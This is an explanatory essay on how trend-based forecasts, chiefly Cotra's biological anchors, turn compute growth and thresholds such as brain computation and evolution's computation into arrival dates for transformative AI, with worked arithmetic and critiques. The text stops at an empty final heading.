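# Threshold judgments in trend-based forecasts of transformative AI

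## How a trend and a threshold give a date

Some forecasters predict when AI will change the world on a large scale by surveying experts, and some by weighing the arguments and trusting their intuition. Others take a quantity that people have measured for years, such as the computing that goes into the largest AI systems, assume it will keep growing at some rate, and find the year in which it reaches a value they have fixed beforehand. The growing quantity is the trend, and the value at which they say the target achievement will arrive is the threshold.

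The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared the amount of computing that developers could afford in each future year with the amount she thought they would need to train transformative AI. Her median date was 2050.

These forecasts rely on judgment mostly for the threshold, since nobody has yet built transformative AI and so nobody can look up what it requires. But "threshold" covers two different judgments, and extending a measured trend takes some judgment too.

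### Units and targets

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. A count in FLOP measures total work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Training a model takes some total number of FLOP, and a chip (or, by analogy, a brain) runs at some number of FLOP/s. Because the totals are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^23 FLOP.

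A raw count of FLOP misses part of the progress, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with less arithmetic. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms. If a training run performs four times as many operations as an earlier one, and its algorithms need half as many operations for the same result, its effective compute is eight times as large. The gain is measured from a base year. Cotra uses 2020, so her threshold is the number of FLOP needed to train the system with 2020 algorithms.

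Cotra was trying to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She made this concrete as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Filan (2021), she said that the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, would then double every two and a half. The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she put growth at roughly 0.1% a year before it and roughly 1% a year after.

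AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a looser term that usually means AI that can do almost everything people can do with their minds. Because writers differ on the details, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term and forecasts narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Cotra avoided the term because a definition based on effects let her skip the arguments over whether the system must be a single program or whether it has feelings.

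### The formula, worked once

With a growth rate and a threshold in hand, finding the date is "a matter of simple division", as Scott Alexander puts it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at Cotra's forecast. What one divides is a gap in orders of magnitude:

$$\text{years to arrival} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{threshold}) - \log_{10}(\text{today's level})}{\text{orders of magnitude gained per year}}$$

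A forecast made in 2020 could base today's level on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released that year. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020) gives the arithmetic for GPT-3's training compute. The model has 174.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. The product of the three numbers is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 10^23.5. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need about ten years to do that many operations.

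The figure is an estimate from the model's size, and it leaves out the attention operation, which Brown and colleagues say typically uses less than 10% of the total. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the same 3.14 × 10^23, but its figures for the smaller versions of GPT-3 also match the 2020 figures exactly, so it probably repeats the calculation rather than checking it.

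Now suppose the threshold is 10^35 FLOP, which is close to the middle of the range Cotra considered, and suppose effective compute grows 3.6 times a year. The logarithm of 3.6 is 0.556, so each year closes 0.556 orders of magnitude of the gap:

$$\frac{35 - 23.5}{0.556} \approx 20.7$$

That is about 21 years, which gives a date of 2041. Raising the threshold a thousandfold, to 10^38, widens the gap by three orders of magnitude. This adds 3 / 0.556, or about 5.4 years, and moves the date to 2046.

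At this growth rate, each order of magnitude is worth 1.8 years and each doubling about six and a half months, so a thousandfold error shifts the date by about five years. Errors in the starting level therefore matter little. Adding back the missing 10% for attention would bring the date forward by less than a month, and even Alexander's rounding of GPT-3 down to 10^23 pushes it back by only about eleven months. The choice of threshold matters much more, because the plausible thresholds are so far apart. Cotra told Filan that her model's estimates of the computation a transformative model needs span about 22 orders of magnitude.

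### Judgment in the trend

The growth rate deserves more suspicion than the starting level. The 3.6 is the yearly growth in effective compute that, on Alexander's account, Cotra expected, as did Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. The actual figure since 2020 has been nearer 10.7, mostly because algorithms improved faster than they had assumed. (Confusingly, 3.6 also turns up in Alexander's essay as the measured growth of physical compute alone, before any gain from algorithms.)

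Using a single constant rate also simplifies Cotra's method. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, summarizes her method as a fast scale-up to 2025 followed by slower growth. She assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years, and algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. Together, these trends multiply effective computation by about 2.5 a year. Slower growth makes the forecast date more sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold by an order of magnitude delays the date by 2.5 years at this rate, compared with 1.8 years at 3.6 times a year.

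She also assumed that prices would level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, and that spending on a training run would never exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest country. With limits like these, the formula may not give a date, because a high enough threshold is never reached. The records stop at the present, so forecasters have to judge how long the trend will continue at the same rate.

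In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, forecast hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces Cotra's values with their median answers, leaves her compute requirement unchanged, and finds that the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to around 2090. The superforecasters' departures from her figures turned out to be in the wrong direction. Changing the trend inputs alone moved the date by about forty years, so the trend half of the calculation also depends on judgment. Unlike the threshold, though, the trend can be checked every year against new figures for prices, spending and algorithms, so a forecaster who chose the wrong growth rate finds out fairly quickly.

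### Two judgments in one word

A threshold such as 10^35 FLOP depends on two judgments. The definition is which achievement counts as the arrival of transformative AI, and the requirement is how much compute, or what test score, that achievement needs. People who argue over AI dates often mistake a disagreement about one for a disagreement about the other.

Two forecasters can both accept Cotra's definition, a tenfold speed-up in economic growth, and still set different compute requirements. One thinks that a model trained on short tasks with quick feedback could cause the speed-up, and sets the requirement at 10^32 FLOP. The other thinks the model would have to learn from tasks that take months or years, and sets it at 10^37. Both values are within the range Cotra thought plausible. If compute grows 3.6 times a year, the formula gives 2035 for the first and 2044 for the second. The gap comes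 from a disagreement about machine learning, which discussing the meaning of "transformative" would not settle.

A forecast can also keep the requirement and change the definition, which is easier to miss. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, summarised her forecast in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* and called it the one he found most informative. But he applied it to what he calls PASTA, AI systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The formula then gives the same year for two events that needn't happen together. Such systems might exist for some time before the world economy starts doubling every two and a half years, if factories, regulation or slow adoption hold growth back.

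Karnofsky's mistake, if it is one, is probably not large, given how coarse the numbers are. Epoch AI suspects in its summary that Cotra would have used the same biological estimates with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI, because the forecast depends mostly on the estimates and little on the exact definition. Her own account in the Filan interview fits this. She reasoned from a virtual human, a program able to do whatever a remote worker can do about as well and as cheaply, and used the brain as a guide to how large such a program would have to be. A transformative model doesn't need to be quite that capable, so she thought one might subtract an order of magnitude, but she then added back more than that because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. In the worked example, an order of magnitude shifts the date by 1.8 years. The definition enters the calculation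 through this adjustment and almost nowhere else, which makes her number easy to reuse but leaves it somewhat unclear what the number forecasts.

In other cases the date seems to depend heavily on the definition, and is of little use without it. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These achievements sound nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see how machines could beat people at every task and still leave an occupation that couldn't be automated. Some of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, and the AI Futures team does say that the survey showed very large framing effects.

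Defining a milestone precisely doesn't establish the threshold for reaching it. The Automated Coder is about as precisely defined as any milestone proposed in the field, and the AI Futures team forecasts it by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Yet in the same document, team member Daniel Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80% success rate on one-month tasks would be enough, or whether it would take hundred-year tasks.

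The same document also applies the method to revenue. In December 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. A threshold of $100 trillion, most of the world economy, is 3.7 orders of magnitude higher. The trend covers 0.61 orders of magnitude a year, so it reaches the threshold in six years, at the end of 2031, as the AI Futures team found. The team notes that it is unclear what revenue would correspond to AGI. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward by a year and seven months without changing the definition of AGI.

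Stating the requirement in FLOP also assumes that compute is the scarce input. Cotra's forecast estimates the year when training a single transformative model becomes affordable, and she used that as a proxy for the year when transformative AI arrives. She told Filan that transformative AI could arrive sooner if several specialised models together had a transformative effect before any single model could, or later if developers had enough compute but lacked the data or training environments.

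Forecasters have taken their thresholds mainly from four places:

- The brain's computation: they estimate how many FLOP/s a human brain performs, and ask when machines will match it or when developers could train a network on that scale.
- Evolution's computation: they add up the operations that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, on the theory that a search of that size is certainly enough to produce human intelligence.
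- Task length: they ask how long a task, in skilled-human time, an AI must be able to complete before it can replace the people who do such work.
- The share of work automated: they ask what fraction of the tasks in the economy, or in AI research itself, AI must be able to do.

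## The brain's computation as the threshold

The oldest of these thresholds is the speed at which the human brain computes. On this view, human-level AI becomes possible in the year when a computer matches that speed. The comparison doesn't include training, so the threshold is a speed, whereas Cotra's thresholds are total amounts of computation.

### Why Moravec's date kept moving

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, began forecasting this way in the early 1970s, while he was trying to make computers see. Most AI researchers then thought their machines were fast enough, but Moravec thought they were too slow. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs and joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

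Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole image of a million points. One such operation would be subtracting the local average from every point. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds per operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this figure by a factor of ten, because a general-purpose computer can skip operations that a given picture doesn't need. He thought engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years.

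Nobody paid for the attempt. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back at how his forecast had changed since then:

| When he made the forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a project on the scale of Apollo, for a few billion dollars | about ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer, built with the kind of effort that goes into weapons laboratories | about 20 years later |
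| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computation rose a hundredfold over this period, but that explains little of the delay. In 1974 he needed a machine that delivered a few hundred operations per second per dollar. By the late 1990s he needed 10^11, about eight and a half orders of magnitude more. The higher brain estimate accounts for two of those orders, and the other six and a half come from cutting the budget from billions of dollars to a thousand.

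Moravec cut the hardware budget in his forecast because he no longer expected anyone to spend millions of dollars on AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, and suggested $1,000 for the "brain". His forecast date therefore depended on both a speed threshold and a price threshold, but mostly on the price.

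The last revision barely moved the date, even though the threshold rose tenfold and the price fell tenfold. By then computers were improving faster. Moravec's chart of 150 machines showed computing per dollar growing a thousandfold every ten years, where it had once taken twenty. At the older rate the hundredfold change would have cost about 13 years, and at the newer one it cost under seven. (The 1998 paper gives the 2020s, slightly earlier than the "about 2030" he remembered in 2004.)

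Moravec derived his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose function neuroscientists understand unusually well. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Moravec's robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000.

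Most of this estimate rests on measurement, but the last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain, depends on a judgment about what to scale by. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts he gives in 1998, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, differ only by a factor of a thousand, so scaling by them would give 10^12. The same retina data can therefore support a threshold of 10^12 if scaled by neuron count or 10^14 if scaled by volume.

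Moravec's check on the higher figure is weak. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain used its computing power with about one thirtieth efficiency at chess. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

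### Kurzweil and Legg

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who made this kind of forecast famous, estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second and expected human-level AI in 2029. His threshold is a hundred times Moravec's, but at a growth rate of a thousandfold every ten years, it would be reached less than seven years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared several estimates of the brain's processing power, and in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

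In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, extended the same hardware trend and projected that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He gave no figure for the brain's computation. Instead, he concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years several lines of work on learning systems would produce something able to fill the role of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. His most likely date for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036.

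Legg's date has stayed the same, while Moravec's moved later. *Shane Legg*, a Frontier Voices profile compiled from his public statements, reports that in December 2025 he still expected "minimal AGI" in about two years. It describes 2028 as his even-odds date since 2009, but 2028 was his average, and his long tail of later dates puts the even-odds year somewhat earlier. It's hard to know how much credit he deserves for this consistency, because a date based on a hunch about algorithms has no yearly figures to test it against and so gives him few reasons to revise it.

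### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gave a more careful answer. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, partly to supply a number for Cotra's forecast, and consulted more than 30 experts. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks with the right software, not the minimum needed. He notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

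He called his main approach the mechanistic method. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass through junctions called synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and each receives between 0.1 and 2 spikes a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by this rate gives a total of between 10^13 and about 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

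In the simplest models, a synapse is a single number, its weight, which sets how strongly a spike affects the receiving neuron, so imitating one event takes about one operation. A fuller model also has to represent how synapses change with experience and whether the receiving neuron fires. Allowing roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per event covers these processes and gives the range Carlsmith found plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

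The numbers of synapses and spikes have been roughly measured, but any estimate of the computation needed for each spike at a synapse depends on a judgment about which details of the brain matter. Chemical signals drift between cells, electrical fields from neurons affect their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells may also take part in the brain's work. If such processes matter to thinking, the estimate rises. Carlsmith thought the considerations pointing to lower numbers were stronger.

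Moravec's functional method takes the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. In a hypothetical example for the visual cortex, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture, or 10^11 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. If it did all the work of a region making up a hundredth of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^13 FLOP/s. But nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina, which is better understood, may not resemble the rest of the brain. Carlsmith took the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his range wasn't much too low. Newer network models of retinal neurons gave higher estimates, which he trusted even less.

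Carlsmith based the limit method on physics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) describes Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain can perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The argument doesn't show how far below this ceiling the brain operates. Carlsmith didn't consider it airtight, but some of the experts he spoke to were quite confident in arguments of this kind.

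The last method estimates the brain's computing capacity from its internal communication, since neurons can only compute with the signals that reach them. Carlsmith had discussed it with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020) summarises their exchanges. Carlsmith hadn't vetted the method's estimates and included it mostly to encourage further work.

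Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He asked readers not to put much weight on these numbers, and his interviewees may have leaned towards low estimates. Neuroscientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also noticed that some experts started from a simple model that had worked and asked for proof that it left out something important, while others started from the brain's full biophysical complexity and asked for proof that anyone could simplify it. The evidence is so thin that whichever side has to supply the proof tends to lose. I think the dispute over the brain's FLOP/s is mainly about who has to supply the proof, and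 better data on synapse counts wouldn't resolve it.

Carlsmith lists a V100 graphics chip at about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for $1 billion. The V100 matched Moravec's threshold at the start of the 2020s, the decade he had forecast, but at ten times his price. (He counted instructions, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) Fugaku came within a factor of three of Legg's forecast for 2020. Both men had extended the trend well, but no program running on a V100 could do a person's work. Moravec and Kurzweil had both recognised that software was a separate problem and offered further arguments about it. Memory is another constraint. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

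### Estimates since 2020

Forum writers have since proposed both higher and lower estimates. *Structural estimates of human computation* uses the brain's heat to estimate 1.7 × 10^24 logical operations, compared with 10^22 to 10^23 in similar studies. By the post's figures, a V100 uses about 200,000 transistor switches for each floating-point operation. Counting each switch as a logical operation would reduce the total to roughly 10^19 FLOP/s, still ten thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate. But if 1.7 × 10^24 is a rate per second, it exceeds the physical limit, because even at Landauer's minimum energy per operation, a brain working that fast would give off about five kilowatts.

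By contrast, *Biological computing underhang* claims that larger artificial networks should out-compute the human cortex. It argues that about 14 layers of a simple network can imitate one area of the cortex in about four milliseconds, while GPT-3 passes through 192 such layers in under two milliseconds. However, this compares only depth and speed, and the cortex has many areas and circuits running in parallel. Without a count of those, the comparison doesn't yield a figure in FLOP/s.

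*Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, a theory article in *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience*, raises a more basic objection. It argues that devices able to replicate people would need new computing paradigms. If so, no FLOP/s figure would be a suitable threshold.

### From a lifetime of thinking to 10^28 FLOP

To forecast when developers can train a system, one needs a total, and the simplest way to get one is to multiply the brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up. Cotra calls this the lifetime anchor. She takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an intelligent person to go from infancy to peak productivity:

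$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The length of a childhood is among the more certain figures in this field, though stopping at age 32 is a choice. The brain's speed is Carlsmith's uncertain estimate, and his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over those 32 years. GPT-3 used about a third of the central figure of 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, passed it in 2022 without transforming the economy.

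Epoch AI reports a median of about 10^28 for this anchor, ten thousand times the raw product. Cotra's first adjustment multiplied the raw product by a thousand, to 10^27, for several reasons. GPT-3 read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and physics that a machine would have to learn. Christiano had also found that human products tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts but only one to three more to run, and Cotra thought that training resembles manufacture.

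Each of these is a reason to raise the figure, but none determines by how much, and she says she settled on three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily". Readers can easily miss this increase. Epoch AI's summary, for example, presents 10^27 as the result of plugging in the brain's FLOP/s, but that number already includes the thousandfold increase.

Cotra based the second adjustment on the behaviour of companies. Training AlphaStar took roughly 10^23 FLOP and cost about a million dollars. She reasoned that if that much computation, or a little more, could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 to about zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, all from the lower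 half, which moved the median to the old 65th percentile. That shift probably accounts for the last factor of ten.

The weak point in Cotra's market argument is that companies spend when they expect a profit, and in 2020 few believed that a much larger training run would be profitable. The absence of such a run is therefore weaker evidence that it would have failed. Cotra gave the whole lifetime anchor a 5% weight, the lowest of her six. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth used earlier, the two adjustments delay the date by about seven years, as much as moving from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

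### Whether AI needs a brain's worth of computation

Moravec's best argument that machines might need less computation than the brain was an analogy with flight. Birds proved that flying was possible, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, engineers had far surpassed them without copying feathers. Carlsmith also notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. Brains are also inefficient at tasks evolution did not prepare them for. Moravec put a person's speed at general-purpose calculation below one instruction per second, so a machine can match people at arithmetic with almost no computing power. Even his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain allows only 1,000 per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He was relying on efficient programs that would imitate the combined effect of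 a thousand neurons at a time.

A machine's training also carries over to its copies. Each person has to learn to read separately, but a developer can train a program once and duplicate it. A training run that used a thousand human lifetimes of computation would come to only a thousandth of a lifetime per copy if a million copies were then put to work.

However, evolution had strong reasons to economise, because neurons use energy. Moravec observed in 1978 that the circuits whose wiring biologists had traced were efficient and clever, since waste would have been a disadvantage. Christiano's comparisons suggest that engineers usually do worse than nature, at least at first. On this view, the brain's computation is closer to a minimum for the threshold than to a fair estimate of it.

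Moravec supported the link between hardware and ability with results in computer vision. A machine running a million instructions per second could follow a white line, and one running a hundred million could follow a road. He took these results as proof that computing power determines how fast machine abilities improve. They do show that abilities came with faster machines, but the most demanding task on his list, finding three-dimensional objects in clutter, required 10^10 instructions per second, ten thousand times less than his figure for the brain.

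The harder problem for the whole approach is that the brain's speed measures only the computation needed to run an existing mind, and training can take far more. ResNet-152 uses 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks Moravec's mistake was to ignore training. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes his view that the right figure for training lies somewhere between the computation in a human childhood, in which an already intelligent learner gets what it can from its experience, and the computation in evolution, in which blind chance eventually finds something good. Cotra estimates about 10^41 FLOP for evolution, 17 orders of magnitude more than for a childhood.

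## Evolution's computation as the threshold

The evolution anchor, the largest of Cotra's six estimates, sets the threshold at all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. This includes the evolutionary search that produced the newborn brain, which the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP leaves out. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding of intelligence, so developers who could run a search of the same size ought to be able to find it again, even if they had no understanding of it either.

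Moravec and others had long pointed to evolution as a reason for confidence about AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, creating intelligence can't be extremely difficult, because a blind process did it, so engineers will probably find their own way to do it. In the second, engineers copy the process by running evolutionary algorithms, which vary a population of designs and keep the best, on computers fast enough to match evolution's search. Only the second version gives a threshold, because it specifies what the computers have to match.

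### Where 10^41 comes from

Cotra multiplies the time that nervous systems have existed by the computation they performed each second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first ones to the point where animals split off from other complex organisms, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. (It is nearer 2 × 10^16, and elsewhere she speaks of a billion years, which would be 3 × 10^16.)

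For the computation going on at any moment, she started from nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at a time. She credits each with about 10,000 FLOP/s, since *C. elegans*, the best-studied species, has about 7,500 synapses. Together they perform

$$10^{21}\ \text{creatures} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24, which is nearly as much. But there have been billions of people for only a moment of evolutionary time. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before farming at under ten million, which on the same assumption gives less than 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' share. Cotra concluded that the average ancestor was tiny. She gave it a nematode's computing power, gave its generation a nematode-sized population, and multiplied by the time:

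$$10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{16}\ \text{s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Evolution's estimated computation is 17.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, the formula gives 2051, about eleven years later than for a threshold of 10^35 FLOP. At the 2.5-fold growth that Cotra's assumptions imply, it gives 2064, unless her limits on prices and spending stop the trend first.

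### How the errors add up

The estimate multiplies its inputs, so errors in their exponents add. Cotra's range for the nematode population extends a factor of ten in either direction. The computation per worm is less certain. If Carlsmith's ranges for spike rates and FLOP per spike also hold for a worm, which is doubtful, its 7,500 synapses need between 750 and 1.5 million FLOP/s.

| Input | Low | Cotra's value | High |
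|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures alive at once | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| FLOP/s per creature | 750 | 10^4 | 1.5 × 10^6 |
| Seconds since the first neurons | 10^16 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Total FLOP | 7.5 × 10^38 | 10^41 | 4.5 × 10^44 |

The two ends differ by nearly six orders of magnitude, or a little over ten years at 3.6-fold annual growth. This is the worst case, in which all three errors point the same way. If the errors were independent and each was typically an order of magnitude, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about 1.7 (√3) orders of magnitude.

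Shulman and Bostrom had earlier estimated the same quantity from insects. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly and a deliberate overestimate, then multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating all of them for a billion years would take 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's total.

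The gap comes from three choices that are each reasonable on their own but together move the threshold by three and a half orders of magnitude. Cotra's worms have 302 neurons each, which gives about a thirtieth as many neurons in total as the insects. Her 10,000 FLOP/s per worm works out to about 33 per neuron, also a thirtieth of the insect figure. Rounding the period down to 10^16 seconds accounts for the remaining factor of three.

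More realistic neuron models would widen the disagreement. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s, and finer models take thousands of times more. Allowing for all these levels of detail, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning evolution within a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. (Multiplying out their inputs seems to put the lower end nearer 10^34.)

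They judged this out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Ordinary computers then took about 6.7 years to improve by an order of magnitude. At that rate, closing a gap of 17.5 orders of magnitude would take 117 years, compared with 31 years if growth were 3.6-fold a year. Much of the difference arises because the faster rate also includes bigger budgets and better algorithms.

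### Worms that were nobody's ancestors

Nematodes account for most of the estimated computation, and the worms now living in the soil did nothing to produce the human brain. Some critics find counting them so absurd that they distrust the rest of Cotra's report.

She uses the nematodes more narrowly than that complaint suggests, as a stand-in for our small ancestors, whose numbers nobody can count. Still, 10^21 is the population of an entire phylum, while our ancestors at any one time belonged to a single species. If only one in a million of the small creatures alive was in our line of descent, the total would fall to 10^35, and the date would move from 2051 to 2041.

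The best argument for counting every animal's computation is that a blind search has to run its failures too. Someone rerunning evolution from the first neurons wouldn't know which worm's descendants would matter, and would have to simulate them all. Rivals, predators and prey also shaped the species that did lead to us. This argument supports the total as an estimate of what a blind search would need, but it is weaker support for the total as an estimate of what a competent developer would need. The size of the total also doesn't depend on choosing worms, since counting insects raised it.

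### The environment evolution got for free

Neurons fire in response to their environment. The planet supplied evolution with light, food, weather and enemies, but a computer rerunning evolution would have to calculate them. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, and Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, both raised this objection to the evolution anchor. In a 2023 draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the criticisms of the anchor and tried to estimate how far each one moves it.

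Sempere offered two comparisons for the computation needed to simulate an environment. Running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran at about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which are negligible compared with 10^41. But a single game could not hold 10^21 creatures. If every worm needed its own copy of Minecraft, the environment would take about 5 × 10^48 FLOP and push the forecast date back by about 14 years.

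Forum commenters have also estimated how much computation would be available to simulate the environment. If developers used as much for the environment as for the neurons, the total would double, which would delay the forecast date by about six months. They would then have 10^25 FLOP/s for the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, or 2 × 10^12 for each 10-by-10-metre plot, enough to run four games of Minecraft. Dividing this computation among the worms would give each one 10,000 FLOP/s to simulate everything it touches and senses. Whether this much computation is enough depends on whether the simulation has to be good enough for the landscape or for each animal in it, and nobody knows which.

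At the high end, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose argued that evolution works by changing DNA, so a true upper bound must include the compute needed to simulate molecules. The blogger's estimate starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and its surroundings, and allows one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The total is 10^60 FLOP, which compute growing 3.6-fold a year would reach about 34 years after reaching 10^41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom per second is far too low and the factor of a million is arbitrary.

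Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is one that imitates nature. Developers could design one that rewards reasoning directly and test an animal's competence with far fewer operations than it would take to simulate its whole life. AI programs already learn in very abstract settings, such as games and mathematical proofs.

That reply is plausible, but it removes part of the anchor's appeal. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the smallest world that could still produce intelligence, including how detailed it had to be, how much of the planet it had to cover, and which long periods of little change they could skip. They gave up, partly because each cut replaced a fact about what evolution did with a guess about what was unnecessary.

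### How much better engineers could search

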